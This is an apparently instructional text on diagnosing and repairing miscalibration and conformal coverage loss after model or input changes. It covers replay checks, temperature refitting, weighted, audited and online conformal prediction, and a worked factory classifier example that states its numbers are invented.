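After an alarm, the cheapest checks should come first:

1. Check whether the serving configuration changed. Compare the model version, precision, temperature, padding and software with those in use when the team saved its reference scores.
2. Replay stored inputs through the old and new versions, and do the same with recent inputs.
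3. Label a small random sample of recent inputs, and measure accuracy, calibration and coverage on it.
4. Recalibrate, retrain or roll back, depending on what the first three steps found.

The replay separates a change in the model from a change in the data. For any average, such as mean confidence or set size:

total change = (new version − old version, on stored inputs) + (recent inputs − stored inputs, on the new version)

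The first term is the effect of the model and the second is the effect of the inputs. If nobody changed the model, the first term should be close to zero. When Khan and Tiwari reran Laya at full precision with other batch sizes and input orders, no item's scores moved by more than 0.0001 in total variation. They used one device and one software version, so a team that has changed either should expect more noise.

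The replay cannot detect a change in the correct labels, so the third step is necessary even when the scores have not moved. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves a general limit on what unlabelled inputs can guarantee. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage on new inputs whatever their relation to the labels. The guarantee must then hold even if the labels are now completely random. In that case, a set of s labels out of K contains the true one with probability s/K, so the sets must contain at least 0.9K labels on average, which is nine labels when there are ten classes. Any label-free method that gives useful sets therefore relies on an assumption about the shift.

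The results of the replay and the labelled sample usually point to one of these responses:

| What changed | Accuracy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Holds | Refit the temperature or threshold, or roll back if the flips matter |
| The model | Falls | Roll back |
| The inputs | Holds | Recalibrate for the new inputs |
| The inputs | Falls | Retrain, then recalibrate |
| Neither | Falls | Check the new labels, then retrain on them |

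Rolling back helps only when the model changed. But it is the fastest response, so a team that suspects a new release can roll back first and investigate afterwards.

### Refitting a temperature

To refit a temperature, a team collects the logits and true labels of recent inputs and chooses the temperature with the lowest log-loss, which is the average of −ln p for the true label. After someone halved its temperature, the two-class belt classifier had a confidence of 0.94 but was right only 80% of the time, and its log-loss was 0.62. Doubling the temperature brings confidence back to 0.80 and log-loss down to 0.50, the lowest value any temperature can give.

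If the old version was well calibrated, the team can refit the temperature without labels. It runs both versions on the same inputs and chooses the temperature that brings the new scores closest to the old ones, measured by KL divergence. When Khan and Tiwari deleted eight of Laya's layers, its scores became so flat that the best temperature was 0.09. Refitting reduced the ECE from 55.5% to 2.5% with labels and to 3.6% without them.

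The label-free version copies the original model's faults. On public benchmark questions, the original Laya had a mean confidence of 57% but was right only 37% of the time. Deleting six layers flattened the scores, which happened to offset much of this overconfidence, and the ECE was only 7.5%. Matching the pruned model to the original raised the ECE to 11.3%.

A single temperature also assumes that every input needs the same correction. Yang and colleagues tested quantized language models, and in one group of multiple-choice tests, confidence often fell on correct answers and stayed high on wrong ones. Average confidence may barely move then, even though confidence has become a worse guide to which answers are right. A fitted temperature improved ECE and log-loss, but it could not change the models' accuracy or their agreement with the originals. A team with this problem needs a different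 compression method or the old version.

Any new temperature moves the scores, so the team must recompute its thresholds afterwards.

### Recomputing a conformal threshold

To recompute a conformal threshold, the team runs labelled examples through the exact configuration in use and repeats the original calculation. In the audit by Doula and Mühlhäuser, thresholds recomputed this way kept average coverage near the 90% target. If the team doesn't know which configuration is in use, it can safely use the largest threshold among the likely ones, but the prediction sets will be larger.

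If the replay shows that only the model changed, the team can reuse its original calibration examples, which already have labels. If the inputs changed too, it generally needs new labels, and a small sample makes the new threshold imprecise. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact distribution of the coverage that a threshold will achieve on an unlimited number of new inputs:

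coverage ~ Beta(m, n − m + 1), where m = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

With 200 labels and a 90% target, m is 181, and coverage will be between about 86% and 94% in 95% of cases. With 1,000 labels, the range narrows to 88–92%, the figure Angelopoulos and Bates give.

### Repairing prediction sets when the inputs change

#### Weighted conformal prediction

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a team can correct the threshold without new labels. Suppose half the calibration parts were simple and half hard, and the threshold covers 98% of simple parts and 82% of hard ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but it falls to 86% if hard parts rise to 75% of the total. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the threshold is too low when the calibration data over-represents the group with lower scores.

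Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gives each calibration example a weight w equal to how much more common such inputs have become. Here the weight is 0.5 for simple parts and 1.5 for hard ones. For a new input x, calibration example i gets this share of the total weight:

w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

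The remaining share belongs to the new input, whose score the method treats as infinite. The team sorts the calibration scores and adds up their shares until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.

The method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, that the old data included every kind of input that now occurs, and that the weights are right. In practice, a team has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on a regression task, predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections. Under a simulated shift, ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the true values. Using the exact weights raised coverage to 90.8%.

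Weighting makes coverage less predictable, because a few examples can carry most of the weight. A common estimate of the effective sample size is:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The 1,000 calibration parts in the example above have an effective sample size of 800. If only 5% of the calibration parts had been hard and half the new ones were, the weights would be 10 for hard parts and 0.53 for the rest, and the effective sample size would be only about 190. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the extra variation is intrinsic to the shift. A team can allow for it by aiming for higher coverage than it needs.

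#### Paired inputs from the old and new source

Sometimes a team can record the same objects in the old and new conditions. For example, a factory that replaces a camera can run both cameras over the belt for a day. Doula uses unlabelled pairs like these to train a network that converts old images into the new style. The team then uses the network to convert the labelled calibration images and computes a threshold from the converted images.

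The conversion is imperfect, so Doula corrects for the remaining difference. It measures how much less confident the classifier is on real new images than on converted ones, using a one-sided KS gap with a margin for sampling error, and subtracts the result from the allowed error rate α. With α = 0.1 and a gap of 0.04, including the margin, Doula would set the threshold for 94% coverage. The correction assumes that the scores of the true labels have shifted no more than the confidences have.

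The correction was needed in only 11 of 328 test configurations. Without it, coverage in each of the 11 was more than one percentage point below the target, and averaged 87.9%. The correction raised coverage above the target in all 11, to an average of 97.8%, but made the prediction sets about 1.8 times as large.

#### Audited conformal prediction

With a few hundred labels from the new population, a team can recompute the threshold and restore average coverage, but coverage may still be very low for some inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses half the new labels to train an audit model, which predicts whether the classifier is right on each input, and the other half to set the threshold.

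There are two main ways to use the audit model. The first replaces the classifier's scores. With two classes, if the audit model outputs a 70% probability that the classifier is right, the predicted class gets a score of 0.7 and the other class gets 0.3. The second keeps the original scores but adjusts the threshold based on the audit model's estimate of the classifier's reliability.

The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but the new labels must represent the population in use. The first version guarantees average coverage even if the audit model is poor. Coverage on the hardest inputs depends on how good the audit model is.

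Zhou, Fathony and colleagues tested this on a tumour classifier trained on images from one hospital. In the new population, 10% of images came from another hospital. With 500 new labels, the results were:

| Method | Coverage, all images | Coverage, least reliable images | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold only | 90.1% | 19.7% | 1.04 |
| Audit model replaces the scores | 90.1% | 78.8% | 1.05 |
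| Audit model adjusts the threshold | 90.9% | 83.7% | 1.09 |
| Retrained classifier | 90.1% | 88.8% | 1.25 |

The classifier was least reliable on images whose closest neighbours it mostly got wrong. Changing only the threshold left the true label out of the prediction set for four fifths of these images, even though the coverage chart looks fine. Retraining included the true label most often for these images but gave larger sets overall. With only two classes, a set containing both labels gives no information, and the retrained classifier produced such a set for at least a quarter of all images.

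#### Online conformal prediction

If the inputs keep changing, any fixed threshold will eventually be out of date. Adaptive conformal inference, described earlier, adjusts after every label. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) applies the update directly to the threshold, so a miss raises it and a covered label lowers it, by amounts that depend on the step size. In Dubey and Huo's test with philosophy questions, an online method kept the miss rate close to its 10% target.

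The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A method that listed every class for nine inputs out of ten and no class for the tenth would satisfy it but be useless. The step size is also hard to choose. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, large fixed steps adapted quickly but made the threshold swing even when nothing had changed, while small or shrinking steps adapted slowly to sudden changes. Their method, DriftOCP, tests for drift and updates its calibration data when it detects any. Over four simulated streams of 10,000 predictions, it did about as well as adaptive conformal inference with the best step size chosen in hindsight. Its theory assumes independent data and a label after every prediction.

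Those labels also have to be right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) shows that as errors in the feedback became more common on CIFAR-100, coverage moved away from its 90% target and the sets grew. A short calculation explains why. Suppose the system records 5% of misses as covered and 5% of covered labels as misses. The threshold settles when recorded misses reach 10%, so the true miss rate r satisfies:

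0.95r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.10

This gives r = 5.6%, so the sets are larger than necessary. If 10% of the records were wrong, the threshold would settle only when the sets always contained the correct label.

### A worked deployment

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier on the belt sorts parts into ten classes, and an inspector checks each part for every defect in its prediction set. Missed defects are expensive, so the coverage target is 98%. The team computed the threshold from 1,000 labelled parts:

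⌈1,001 × 0.98⌉ = 981

The 981st smallest nonconformity score was 0.950, so each prediction set includes every class with a softmax score of at least 0.05. By the Beta formula, coverage at this threshold should be between 97.0% and 98.8%.

The belt carries 10,000 parts a day. On Monday, the team releases a version with 4-bit weights, and the charts show:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 1,000 labelled parts | 91.0% | 91.0% |
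| Mean confidence on live parts | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Labels per set on live parts | 1.60 | 1.15 |

Accuracy gives no reason to act, because 13 of the 1,000 labelled parts went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. The standard error of the change is √26 / 1,000, or about 0.5 percentage points, so the true change in accuracy is probably within one point of zero. The fall in average set size to 1.15 does raise an alarm, because with 10,000 parts a day, chance alone would move the average by only about 0.01. The fall could look like an improvement, since it leaves the inspectors less to check.

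**Configuration and replay.** The serving log shows that only the precision changed. The team then runs 5,000 stored parts and 5,000 recent ones through both versions and compares the average set sizes:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parts | 1.60 | 1.16 |
| Recent parts | 1.59 | 1.15 |

The total change is 1.15 − 1.60 = −0.45. The model accounts for 1.16 − 1.60 = −0.44 of it and the inputs for 1.15 − 1.16 = −0.01, so the release is almost certainly the cause.

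The team labels 200 random parts from Tuesday. The predicted class is right for 182 of them, or 91.0% (95% interval 86–94%). The prediction set contains the true label for 186, so coverage is 93.0% (95% interval 88.6–95.8%). At 98% coverage, the team would expect four misses in 200, but it finds 14. The chance of 14 or more misses would be less than one in 10,000 at 98% coverage, and about 0.3% even if the old threshold had given only 97%.

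A fall from 98% to 93% means about 500 more parts a day whose true label is missing from the set. Given the interval, the figure could be between about 220 and 940. If labelling takes several days, the team should restore the old version while it waits.

Because the inputs have not changed, the team can reuse its 1,000 labelled parts to set a new threshold. When it runs them through the new version, 68 of the true labels score above 0.950. That implies coverage of 93.2%, which agrees with the live sample. The 981st smallest score is now 0.992, which becomes the new threshold, so a set now includes any class with a softmax score of at least 0.008.

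The 200 recent labels were not used to choose this threshold, so they can be used to test it. The new sets contain the true label for 196 of the 200 parts, a coverage of 98.0% (interval 95.0–99.2%). The sets average 1.66 labels instead of the original 1.60, so the inspectors have slightly more work than before the release.

If the team had lost its original labelled parts, it could have computed the threshold from the 200 recent ones. The threshold would have been the fourth-largest score, and coverage could have been anywhere from 95.7% to 99.5%. The team would also have needed another sample to test the result.

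The new version is still overconfident by about six points. The inspectors use only the sets, so the team can leave the temperature unchanged. If the factory later wants to weigh inspection costs against the probability of a crack, the team will have to check calibration for each class, refit the temperature if one correction works for all of them, then recompute the threshold.
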